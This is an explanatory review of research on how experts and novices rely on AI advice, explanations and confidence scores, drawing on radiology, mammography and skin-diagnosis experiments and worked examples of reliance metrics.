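# How experts and novices respond to AI explanations and confidence scores

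## AI advice, confidence scores, explanations and what counts as an expert

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Doctors use such systems to diagnose patients, lenders to judge loan applications, and judges to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. The system often adds a confidence score, an explanation, or both. A confidence score is a numerical estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. An explanation is anything offered to justify the answer, from an outlined patch of an X-ray to a paragraph of reasons. Designers hope these additions will lead people to follow the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Whether that happens may depend on how much the person already knows about the task.

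Suppose someone wants to know if a wild mushroom they picked is safe to eat. An app labels it "edible" with a confidence score of 92%, and lists cap shape and gill colour as the features that counted most. A specialist in fungi can consider which species it is and whether those features distinguish it from its poisonous lookalikes. A person without that knowledge learns only that the app reports 92% confidence and gives reasons.

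Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, interviewed 39 people about slides explaining a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The participants were fungus experts, students with strong data skills, and students from the humanities and social sciences. The non-specialists relied solely on the explanations to understand the model's output, and mostly found them insufficient. The experts compared the explanations with what they already knew and objected that toxicity depends on the species, which the charts did not give them. Nobody had to accept or reject advice about a particular mushroom, so the study is evidence of how the groups read an explanation, but not of how many errors each would catch.

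### Kinds of explanation

Feature-based explanations are the most studied. They give each input a weight for how far it pushed the answer one way or the other. SHAP and LIME are two common methods of calculating these weights, which can be shown on an image as a heat map. Example-based explanations show similar past cases, often with their true answers, such as two similar mushrooms that both turned out to be poisonous. A rule-based explanation gives a condition under which the model returns the same answer, and a counterfactual explanation gives a change to the case that would have changed the answer. Language models can also write out reasons in ordinary sentences. An explanation is local if it concerns one case and global if it describes the model's overall behaviour. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025),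 domain experts, who have training and practice in the task itself, seem to rely less on local explanations because they can often decide from the raw data.

A feature weight describes how the model made its prediction, so to find a mistake in it, a person needs some idea of which features should count. This may be why the format of the explanations mattered so much in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), a study in which 26 people thought aloud while predicting incomes and classifying short biographies with AI help. Feature-based explanations did not improve decisions over working alone, and they made people more likely to follow wrong predictions. Example-based explanations, which showed two similar cases with their true answers, reduced that tendency, and people and AI together did better than either alone.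 The tasks needed no special training and most of the participants worked in technology or research, so the study provides little evidence about experts in a field.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The central hypothesis in this research is that experts use explanations and confidence scores to check the AI's advice, while novices take the presence of this information as a sign that the advice is sound.

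Chen and colleagues suggest how people check AI advice. Their participants overrode the AI when they had a strong answer of their own, saw something in the explanation that looked wrong, or knew of a weakness in AI systems that applied to the case. Someone who knows the field should more often have a strong answer and notice problems in the explanation.

Some evidence also suggests that explanations reassure people, though most of it comes from studies that did not compare experts with novices. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with an explanation as well. Adding the explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not further improve their accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people were surer of their decisions when the AI's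 stated certainty was high than when it was low, but explanations had no effect on how sure they were. However, people who knew nothing about a claim rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than no explanation.

Other outcomes are possible. Experts may ignore the extra information, as some of the mycologists did when they declined to interpret the charts and talked about the biology of fungi instead. *Painting the black box white* (2022), on reading ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), draws on an earlier study in which novices gained more from a decision aid than experts, who often discounted it. The extra information may also sway both groups. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations led to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence, among people who reported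 more familiarity with the task.

Experts and novices may both benefit from an explanation that makes an error easy to see. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues with online workers. Turn-by-turn directions to the AI's proposed exit did not help people notice wrong solutions, since following the directions took as much effort as solving the maze. A highlighted path that visibly ran through a wall did help, most of all in the hardest mazes, and spotting that kind of error takes no expertise. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference because people could solve the maze themselves. By the same reasoning, an expert with a routine case may get nothing from even a good explanation.

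*Does More Advice Help?* also cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's performance with and without explanations. That average probably reflects mostly lay people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

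### What "expert" means in a study

Studies use "expert" for different kinds of people. Some compare specialists with generalists, such as a radiologist and an emergency doctor looking at the same chest X-ray, though both are qualified physicians. Others compare people in the same job by years of practice. Chen and colleagues cite research by Cheng and Chouldechova on child welfare caseworkers, in which less experienced workers kept closer to an algorithm's risk scores and senior workers tended to do further screening of their own. Other studies compare trainees with lay people, so a medical student counts as an expert, though the same student would be a novice compared with consultants.

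Self-rating is the loosest definition of "expert". *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) gave 455 online participants a series of personal finance decisions and classed as experts roughly the top 30% on a short questionnaire about their own financial skill. Among participants who got advice on every decision, these self-rated experts switched to the AI's recommendation 38.2% of the time at the end of the series, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. The advice was always sound, but refusing it was not necessarily a mistake, because every problem had two good options and the AI recommended the other one when a participant had already chosen one of them. The gap does establish that people who rate their own skill highly switch less often.

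A stricter approach is to test experts on the task itself. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) kept only the domain experts who had classified all four test examples correctly without help. These experts' trust correlated with how well an explanation matched what they already knew, whereas lay people's trust tended to correlate with how faithfully it reflected the model's workings. This complicates the checking hypothesis, because an explanation can match domain knowledge even when the model relied on something else, and an expert who checked it would then be wrongly reassured.

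Knowledge of AI is separate from knowledge of the domain. Ziadeh and Knoche add skill in data analysis as a third kind and ask researchers to report all three. Microsoft's guidance on overreliance likewise lists low AI literacy and lack of domain expertise as distinct risk factors. In the mushroom interviews, some of the mycologists knew enough to criticise the model but could not read the charts showing what it was doing, while students who read the charts easily lacked the knowledge to criticise it. Studies still report participants' knowledge poorly. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) needed an "unreported" category for participants' knowledge of AI or of the domain. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose users differed in experience, and only five of them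 analysed the effect of that difference.

### Four outcomes

For any single case the advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or rejects it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advice is right** | Right decision | Underreliance |
| **AI advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. To calculate rates of overreliance and underreliance, researchers usually divide the number of mistakes by the number of cases in which that mistake was possible. *From Text to Trust* (2025), for example, defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person followed, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejected. A person who follows two of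 the AI's four wrong recommendations therefore has an overreliance rate of 50%, no matter how many right recommendations the AI also gave.

Other definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance can classify the same behaviour differently. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) compare the share of advice that a person follows with the AI's accuracy. If an AI is right on seven cases out of ten and the person follows its advice on seven, the person neither over-relies nor under-relies by this definition. Yet their final accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they followed. This definition measures how much people rely on the AI but does not measure how well they choose which advice to follow.

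Other definitions require the person to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as abandoning a correct initial answer to follow wrong advice. For example, a clinician overrelies on the AI if they correctly suspect dengue fever but drop the suspicion after it mistakenly reports "no dengue". If the clinician had thought "no dengue" from the start, the case would not be classified at all, because their agreement with the AI could be coincidence rather than deference. Of the studies Raees and Papangelis examined, ten used the four-cell approach, ten used this stricter one and two used a third scheme.

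The choice affects comparisons between experts and novices. Novices more often start with the wrong answer, so the four-cell table counts as overreliance some errors they would have made without the AI. The stricter scheme avoids this, but it only works when people answer before they see the advice, and in many workplaces the advice is on the screen from the start.

### From reliance to accuracy

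In a task with two possible answers, three numbers fix how often the final decision is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *u* the share of its right advice that the person rejects, and *c* the share of its wrong advice that the person corrects. The AI is right on a share *a* of cases, and the person keeps 1 − *u* of those. It is wrong on 1 − *a*, and the person rescues a share *c* of them. So:

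final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

With two options, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so the overreliance rate is 1 − *c*. With more options, a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another, so *c* must include only cases where the final answer is right.

In a hypothetical example, a novice and an expert each decide 100 cases with AI advice. The novice rejects 5% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice. The expert, who is more sceptical and better informed, rejects 20% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice.

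| Correct decisions out of 100 | AI right on 80 | AI right on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 60 |
| Novice with AI | 76 + 2 = 78 | 57 + 4 = 61 |
| Expert with AI | 64 + 10 = 74 | 48 + 20 = 68 |

With the better AI, the expert catches ten errors to the novice's two, but also rejects sixteen right answers to the novice's four, and so finishes four cases behind. The weaker AI makes more errors and gives fewer right answers, so the expert finishes seven cases ahead. If the rejection rates stay fixed, the expert scores higher when the AI's accuracy is below about 73%, and the novice scores higher when it is above that. Catching more errors doesn't always mean scoring higher, so a study that reports only one of these measures can make either group look like the better user of AI.

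In this example, the expert judges the advice better than the novice at both levels of AI accuracy. The gap between *c* and *u* is 30 percentage points for the expert and 5 for the novice. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that without a gap, when a person rejects right and wrong advice equally often, the expected result is never better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 70% of the time, for example, someone who overrides 30% of its advice at random would be right 58% of the time on average. A gap doesn't guarantee a better result than the AI alone, as the 80% column shows, because overriding helps only if the errors caught outnumber the right answers discarded.

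The rate at which people reject AI advice varies in practice. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones, so rates measured with one system may not apply to a more accurate one.

The formula also creates a problem for the reassurance hypothesis. If an explanation persuaded a novice to accept all of the AI's advice, the novice would score 80 with the better AI, two points more than before, but catch no errors. Something similar, on a smaller scale, seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce, so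 the gain came from following right advice more often.

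## Doctors given right and wrong advice on X-rays and mammograms

Radiology is a fairly good field for testing whether training helps people catch wrong advice. Emergency doctors and internists often read chest X-rays themselves, especially on night shifts when no radiologist is available, but they have far less training in it than radiologists. Researchers can show both groups the same X-ray with an incorrect diagnosis and count how many doctors in each group reject it.

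Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran this test with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all practising in the United States or Canada. Each doctor judged eight patients online, using a short clinical history, a chest X-ray they could enlarge and adjust, and a list of findings with a proposed diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were right, and the other two were wrong but had plausible findings to support them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors were told that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the rest that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a record as good as that of experts in the field.

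The doctors either accepted the diagnosis, sometimes with a small change, or rejected it and gave their own. Accuracy was lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, by 40.10 percentage points for radiologists and 37.53 points for the other physicians. The radiologists caught more of the errors than the other physicians did, although expertise seems to have given no protection when judged by these differences alone.

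| Wrong diagnoses caught, out of two | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.54% | 41.73% |
| One | about 44% | about 41% |
| Both | 28.26% | 17.32% |

Since every doctor saw two wrong diagnoses, these shares imply that radiologists rejected about 50% of wrong advice and the other physicians about 38%. Adding each group's difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice shows that radiologists accepted about 90% of right advice and the others about 75%. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two groups only because the non-radiologists were also less accurate with right advice.

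A doctor who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, because six of the eight suggested diagnoses were right. On the same measure, the radiologists scored about 80% and the other physicians about 66%, so overruling the advice raised the radiologists' accuracy overall and lowered the other physicians'. These scores slightly overstate both groups' accuracy, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis counted as a correct answer even if the doctor's own diagnosis was also wrong.

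Radiologists rated the quality of advice labeled as coming from an AI about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than identical advice labeled as coming from "Dr. Johnson" (p = 0.001). The other physicians showed no significant difference. (A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05.) The label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy, so the radiologists' lower opinion of the AI did not lead them to follow it less. Radiologists also rated wrong advice a full point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. The radiologists seem to have been better at sensing that the advice was wrong, though they still accepted the wrong diagnosis about half the time.

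None of the characteristics the researchers measured, including years of practice and attitude to AI, predicted which doctors would follow wrong advice. The sample leaned towards early-career doctors.

### Marking the place on the image

The advice in 2021 came with written findings but nothing marked on the X-ray itself. In a follow-up, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 2023) tested whether arrows pointing to the relevant area would help. They recruited 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists and used the same eight patients, but this time every diagnosis the doctors were shown was correct. Each doctor saw four X-rays with arrows and four without. The researchers left two patients out of the analysis, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to point at, and one because of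 a technical fault.

With arrows, the non-radiologists' accuracy rose by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). The non-radiologists also rated advice with arrows as better. Arrows had little effect on either group's confidence in its own diagnoses.

Every diagnosis in the experiment was right, so it did not test whether doctors catch errors. A doctor who agreed with all the advice without looking at a single X-ray would have scored 100%. The gain therefore shows that arrows made doctors less likely to reject right advice. An arrow pointing at a harmless shadow might make a wrong diagnosis more convincing in the same way. Gaube and colleagues explain that they wanted to test an ideal system, and that a couple of errors among only eight patients might have led doctors to dismiss the advisor as incompetent.

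The results also don't establish that arrows helped non-radiologists more than radiologists. Only one group's gain had a p value below 0.05, but showing that the groups differ requires testing the difference between their gains. That difference was 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points by a rough calculation from the two p values. A difference this large would be unsurprising even if arrows helped both groups equally. The paper's regression models had no term for whether the effect of arrows depended on the doctor's specialty.

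The radiologists also had little room to improve, since they reached 94.61% with arrows and an "AI" label, though arrows seemed to help them considerably on the hardest patient. In a different experiment, with 50 chest X-rays, explanations did help radiologists. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports that radiologists whose AI gave explanations averaged 83.8% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to sick and healthy patients, against 79.1% for those whose AI gave none. Both groups detected 90.4% of disease, so the gain probably came from fewer false alarms.

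In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins, working with radiologists at other hospitals, reused Gaube's eight patients and put the wrong advice back in. Their experiment, published in *Radiology* in November 2024, included 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency physicians. Each doctor looked at the X-ray before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was again right for six patients and wrong for two. One group of doctors saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the proposed disease next to the patient's own. The advice also carried a confidence score, chosen at random between 65% and 94%.

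| Doctors' accuracy | Box on the patient's X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the small difference between the two formats could easily be chance, and the researchers had only 429 readings to detect a difference. They also measured how quickly doctors agreed with the advice, as a sign of relying on it without checking. Doctors who saw boxes agreed faster whether the AI was right or wrong. If the boxes had the same effects in practice as in the table, they would still raise overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time, because doctors accept so much more of its good advice.

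When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that confident boxes especially swayed non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of a typical image offered with low confidence. This fits the idea that novices are reassured by a confident explanation, but it concerns only how readily each group accepted right advice.

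The clearest difference between the groups in catching errors was in how they rated the advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.39 points more useful. Every doctor got some explanation, so the experiment does not show whether radiologists reject wrong diagnoses more often with a box than with no explanation.

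### Mammograms with planted errors

Comparing radiologists with emergency doctors does not separate the effects of training, specialty and daily practice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead compared 27 radiologists in three groups: inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced. Each radiologist classified 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which runs from normal to highly suspicious of cancer. The category helps to decide whether a woman returns to routine screening, comes back early for another scan or has a biopsy.

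Each mammogram came with a category that the readers believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Correctly classified mammograms | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

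When the suggested category was right, the three groups performed almost identically. When it was wrong, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced readers, but they misclassified more than half of the mammograms. Inexperienced readers were also the most influenced by suggested categories that were too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

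Even the inexperienced readers did not simply copy the suggestions, since they gave a different category on about a fifth of the mammograms where the suggestion was right. On a set of 40 mammograms with 12 wrong suggestions, the rates in the table would give an overall accuracy of 62% for inexperienced readers, 64% for moderately experienced ones and 71% for very experienced ones. Only the very experienced readers would match the suggestions alone, which would be right 70% of the time.

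*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. It was also unusual for the AI to make ten correct suggestions and then immediately start getting 30% wrong. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that one safeguard could be for systems to show the probability of each output.

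### Reading alone first

None of these experiments had doctors record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so the results do not separate the doctors' own errors from those the advice caused. Several studies published in 2025 and 2026 also measured what readers did without AI.

In 2021, Rainey, Bond and colleagues tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, most of them in the UK and Ireland (*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 2025). Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them. The participants looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of hands, arms and elbows. They first answered alone, then answered again after seeing a heat map, and finally saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage. The researchers deliberately used a real model that had done well in the laboratory but poorly on hospital images. It was right on only 12 of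 the 21 examinations, and one of its wrong answers had a confidence score of 99.3%.

| Change in accuracy after all AI feedback, in percentage points | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +13.0 | +14.7 |
| AI wrong | −9.6 | −4.3 |

Wrong feedback lowered the students' accuracy more than twice as much as it lowered the qualified radiographers', while right feedback raised both groups' accuracy by about the same amount. Students also said more often that the AI's verdict had changed their minds (32.7% against 19.3%). The difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant, and each participant saw only three examinations, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Students' accuracy on X-rays that showed a problem fell from 63.3% to 50.7% after they saw the heat map alone.

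The sharpest contrast comes from scans of blood vessels in the brain, which radiologists search for aneurysms, weak spots that bulge and can burst. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

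Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar pattern among radiologists still in training. Ten early-stage and ten advanced residents read written reports of 15 invented patients. The advanced residents had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging. Each report included an AI estimate of the patient's cancer risk, and about half the estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The early-stage residents recommended the correct next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents' rate barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. They also trusted the wrong estimates less, with a median trust rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents.

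This study had no condition without AI, and the reports already described what the images showed. The residents therefore only had to judge whether the description fitted the risk estimate. For someone who knows the BI-RADS rules, that is much easier than searching a mammogram for a tumour.

### When the AI misses a cancer

Very experienced readers did much worse when a real AI product missed a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose many cases that the AI had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly flagged.

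On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second in these images. On the wrongly flagged mammograms, however, their median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report on the study, describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers had marked as suspicious without AI. The AI also marked it, but with scores of 35% and 10%, and two readers then considered it suspicious. Low scores like these may have reassured readers about areas that had worried them.

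The study was a small pilot with no comparison group of less experienced readers. Every reader worked without AI first, so tiredness or a change in habits between the rounds could have affected the results. The AI had also missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, a far higher share than a hospital should expect from a working system. With a more ordinary mix of cases, AI support can help experienced readers overall. RSNA describes a 2025 study by J. Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists judged mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, more accurately with AI than without it.

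Experience in a related specialty may not give the same protection. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) studied doctors checking chest X-rays for air trapped around a lung. Emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI help, which suggests they had been missing many of them. The paper concludes that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard", and notes that junior doctors stand to gain the most from right advice and lose the most from wrong advice.

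In every direct comparison here, people with more practice at the task resisted wrong advice better, although in the radiographer study the difference may be due to chance. Their advantage ranged from catching 12 percentage points more errors on Gaube's chest X-rays to complete resistance among the most experienced aneurysm readers. One likely reason for this range is the kind of mistake the AI made. When it marks a healthy blood vessel, an expert can look at that spot and see that nothing is wrong. When it overlooks a tumour, there is no mark to examine, so the expert has to search the whole image as thoroughly as if the AI were not there. The screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, did not search that thoroughly.

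## Skin diagnosis by lay people, medical students and primary care doctors

Everyone in the radiology experiments had some relevant training, and even the least experienced were student radiographers. Doctors and patients differ much more in what they know, and patients can now photograph a mole and ask an AI what it is. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the work on 4 August 2026, but the detailed figures here come from the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department, gives rounded versions of the two main figures for lay people.

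### Two tasks, four displays and two orders

Each lay participant classified 12 photographs as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or nevus (an ordinary mole). Beforehand, they read a short lesson on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours, and answered practice questions. The AI was right on exactly ten of each person's 12 images.

The physicians, who had practised for six years on average, and the medical students had a much harder task. They also saw 12 photographs, but had to type in the three most likely diseases for each, with an auto-complete box that covered 445 skin conditions. Most of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash), Lyme disease or a rare skin lymphoma. Xu and colleagues measured top-1 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the first disease listed is correct,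 and top-3 accuracy, which counts it if any of the three is. The AI was right on about 9.5 of the 12 images, or 79%.

Each participant saw one of four displays. The simplest gave the predicted disease and a confidence score. The others offered a heat map, a set of similar photographs, or a short written explanation. The similar photographs always had the same label as the prediction, so if the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the participant would see melanomas that resembled it. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers' own model made the diagnosis, and they instructed GPT-4V to explain it from the photograph, even when it was wrong.

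The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In the human-first order, participants gave an answer, saw the advice and answered again. In the AI-first order, they saw the advice together with the photograph, answered, and reconsidered after the advice had disappeared. The first answers in the human-first order therefore also measure how well participants did without AI.

### Lay people followed written explanations most

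Lay people classified 69.7% of the images correctly on their own and 75.8% with AI help. Nearly all of the improvement came from mistaking fewer ordinary moles for cancer. Accuracy on moles rose by 11.1 percentage points, while accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
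| Prediction and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People follow the AI more with each step down the table, whether or not it is right. Written explanations gave the largest overall gain because the AI was right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, written explanations would still beat the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But below about 61%, lay people would do better with no AI than with written explanations. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. She says a wrong model hurt lay people more than a right one helped them, and that they gained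 overall because the model was very good.

The statistical evidence on written explanations is weaker than it looks in the table. Compared with the bare prediction, neither the extra gain when the AI was right (p = 0.183) nor the extra loss when it was wrong (p = 0.108) was significant on its own. The combined effect was significant, with written explanations widening the gap between performance with right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (p = 0.032). This supports the claim that written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, but the size of the extra harm from wrong advice is quite uncertain.

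One of the preprint's examples suggests how this happens. The AI labelled an unusual-looking but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the label partly by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the written explanations seldom invented features and more often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay person who has just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign can recognise the argument, but doesn't know from experience how asymmetrical ordinary moles are.

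Lay people also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how much it helped with diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was of low quality, written explanations still raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar photographs. The ratings are only a rough guide because agreement among the dermatologists was fair to moderate, and it is not surprising that beginners struggled to judge explanations that specialists disagreed about.

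When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made lay people's confidence match their accuracy less closely. Zewe reports that people were more confident in their wrong answers.

Xu and colleagues suggest that tools for the public might use similar photographs, because comparing pictures takes more active thought than reading an argument. Their results give only limited support for this. Lay people shown similar photographs lost 17.0 points when the AI was wrong, less than with written explanations but more than with the bare prediction. The choice of photographs may partly explain this. Examples did reduce overreliance in the study by Chen and colleagues, where each came with its true answer, which could differ from the AI's. In the skin study, every photograph had the AI's predicted label, so the photographs could reveal an error only if they looked wrong.

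### Physicians gained most from the bare prediction

Working alone, the physicians put the correct disease first for 11.5% of the images and included it in their top three diagnoses for 16.1%. These scores seem very low, but Xu and colleagues note that they match earlier research. The physicians saw only a photograph and had no patient history or chance to examine the skin. With AI help, top-1 accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points and top-3 accuracy by 43.5.

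| Gain in physicians' accuracy, in percentage points | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Physicians' top-1 accuracy was highest with no explanation and lowest with written explanations, the reverse of the order among lay people. Their top-3 accuracy was highest with heat maps. The ranking is far from certain, and the evidence does not establish that written explanations are worse for physicians than none. Top-1 accuracy was 8.1 points lower with written explanations than with no explanation, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20.7-point disadvantage to a 4.4-point advantage. The preprint gives a p value of 0.268 in its text and 0.205 in a supplementary table, neither close to significance.

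Wrong advice seemed to do the physicians almost no harm. On images where the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by 0 to 2.1 points across the four displays, and none of the changes was significant. Written explanations also appeared to help them judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with written explanations and 0.084 without AI, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Part of that difference may come from the low scores without AI, because accuracy varies too little to correlate strongly with confidence when almost everyone gets almost everything wrong. However, the correlation was higher with written explanations than with the other displays even when the AI was wrong.

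The physicians' confidence rose significantly with written explanations (3.5 points) and heat maps (2.8 points). The 1.8-point rise with the prediction alone was not significant. Written explanations thus brought the largest gain in confidence despite bringing the smallest gain in accuracy, although the differences in confidence between displays were small enough to be due to chance.

### Little to lose

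Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall", which is another name for the checking hypothesis. This hypothesis has a serious problem, because the first diagnoses that the physicians would have compared with the AI's advice were wrong 88.5% of the time.

Low starting accuracy also limits how much harm wrong advice can do, which is called a floor effect. Lay people started at 69.7%, so their accuracy had plenty of room to fall. Physicians saw two or three wrong predictions each. If they could have named 11.5% of those diseases unaided, only about one physician in four would have had any correct answer to lose. Even if wrong advice had persuaded every physician every time, their accuracy on those images would have fallen by only about 11.5 points, less than the 21.1 points that lay people lost.

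Accuracy also misses some cases of overreliance. Suppose a physician looks at a rash caused by Lyme disease and first writes "eczema", then switches to "pityriasis rosea" because the AI suggests it. Both answers are wrong, so the score stays at zero even though the physician followed bad advice. Accuracy on these images can therefore stay the same even if physicians often accept the AI's mistakes. The lay people's task didn't have this problem because it had only two options, so anyone who switched to a wrong answer had to give up the right one.

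Other results suggest that the physicians resisted the AI's advice, both wrong and right. Their top-1 accuracy was about 33%, whereas copying every prediction would have given them about 79%. If wrong advice changed nothing, as the preprint reports, these totals imply that when the AI was right, the physicians put the correct disease first only about 40% of the time. They included it somewhere in their three answers about 70% of the time. Many seem to have kept their own diagnosis at the top and added the AI's below it, which may be sensible in a clinic, where a doctor can test for several possibilities. By contrast, the radiologists in Gaube's 2021 experiment accepted about 90% of right advice.

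So the physicians may have been protected by a general reluctance to change their first answer, which would make them resist good and bad advice equally. If they could tell good advice from bad, they would adopt right diagnoses clearly more often than wrong ones, but top-1 accuracy cannot measure how often they adopted wrong ones. According to the preprint, the lay and physician experiments are not directly comparable because the groups had different tasks. They also had different AI models and images.

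### Medical students on the physicians' task

Comparing the medical students with the physicians avoids the difference in task, because both groups saw the same kinds of images with the same AI help. Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

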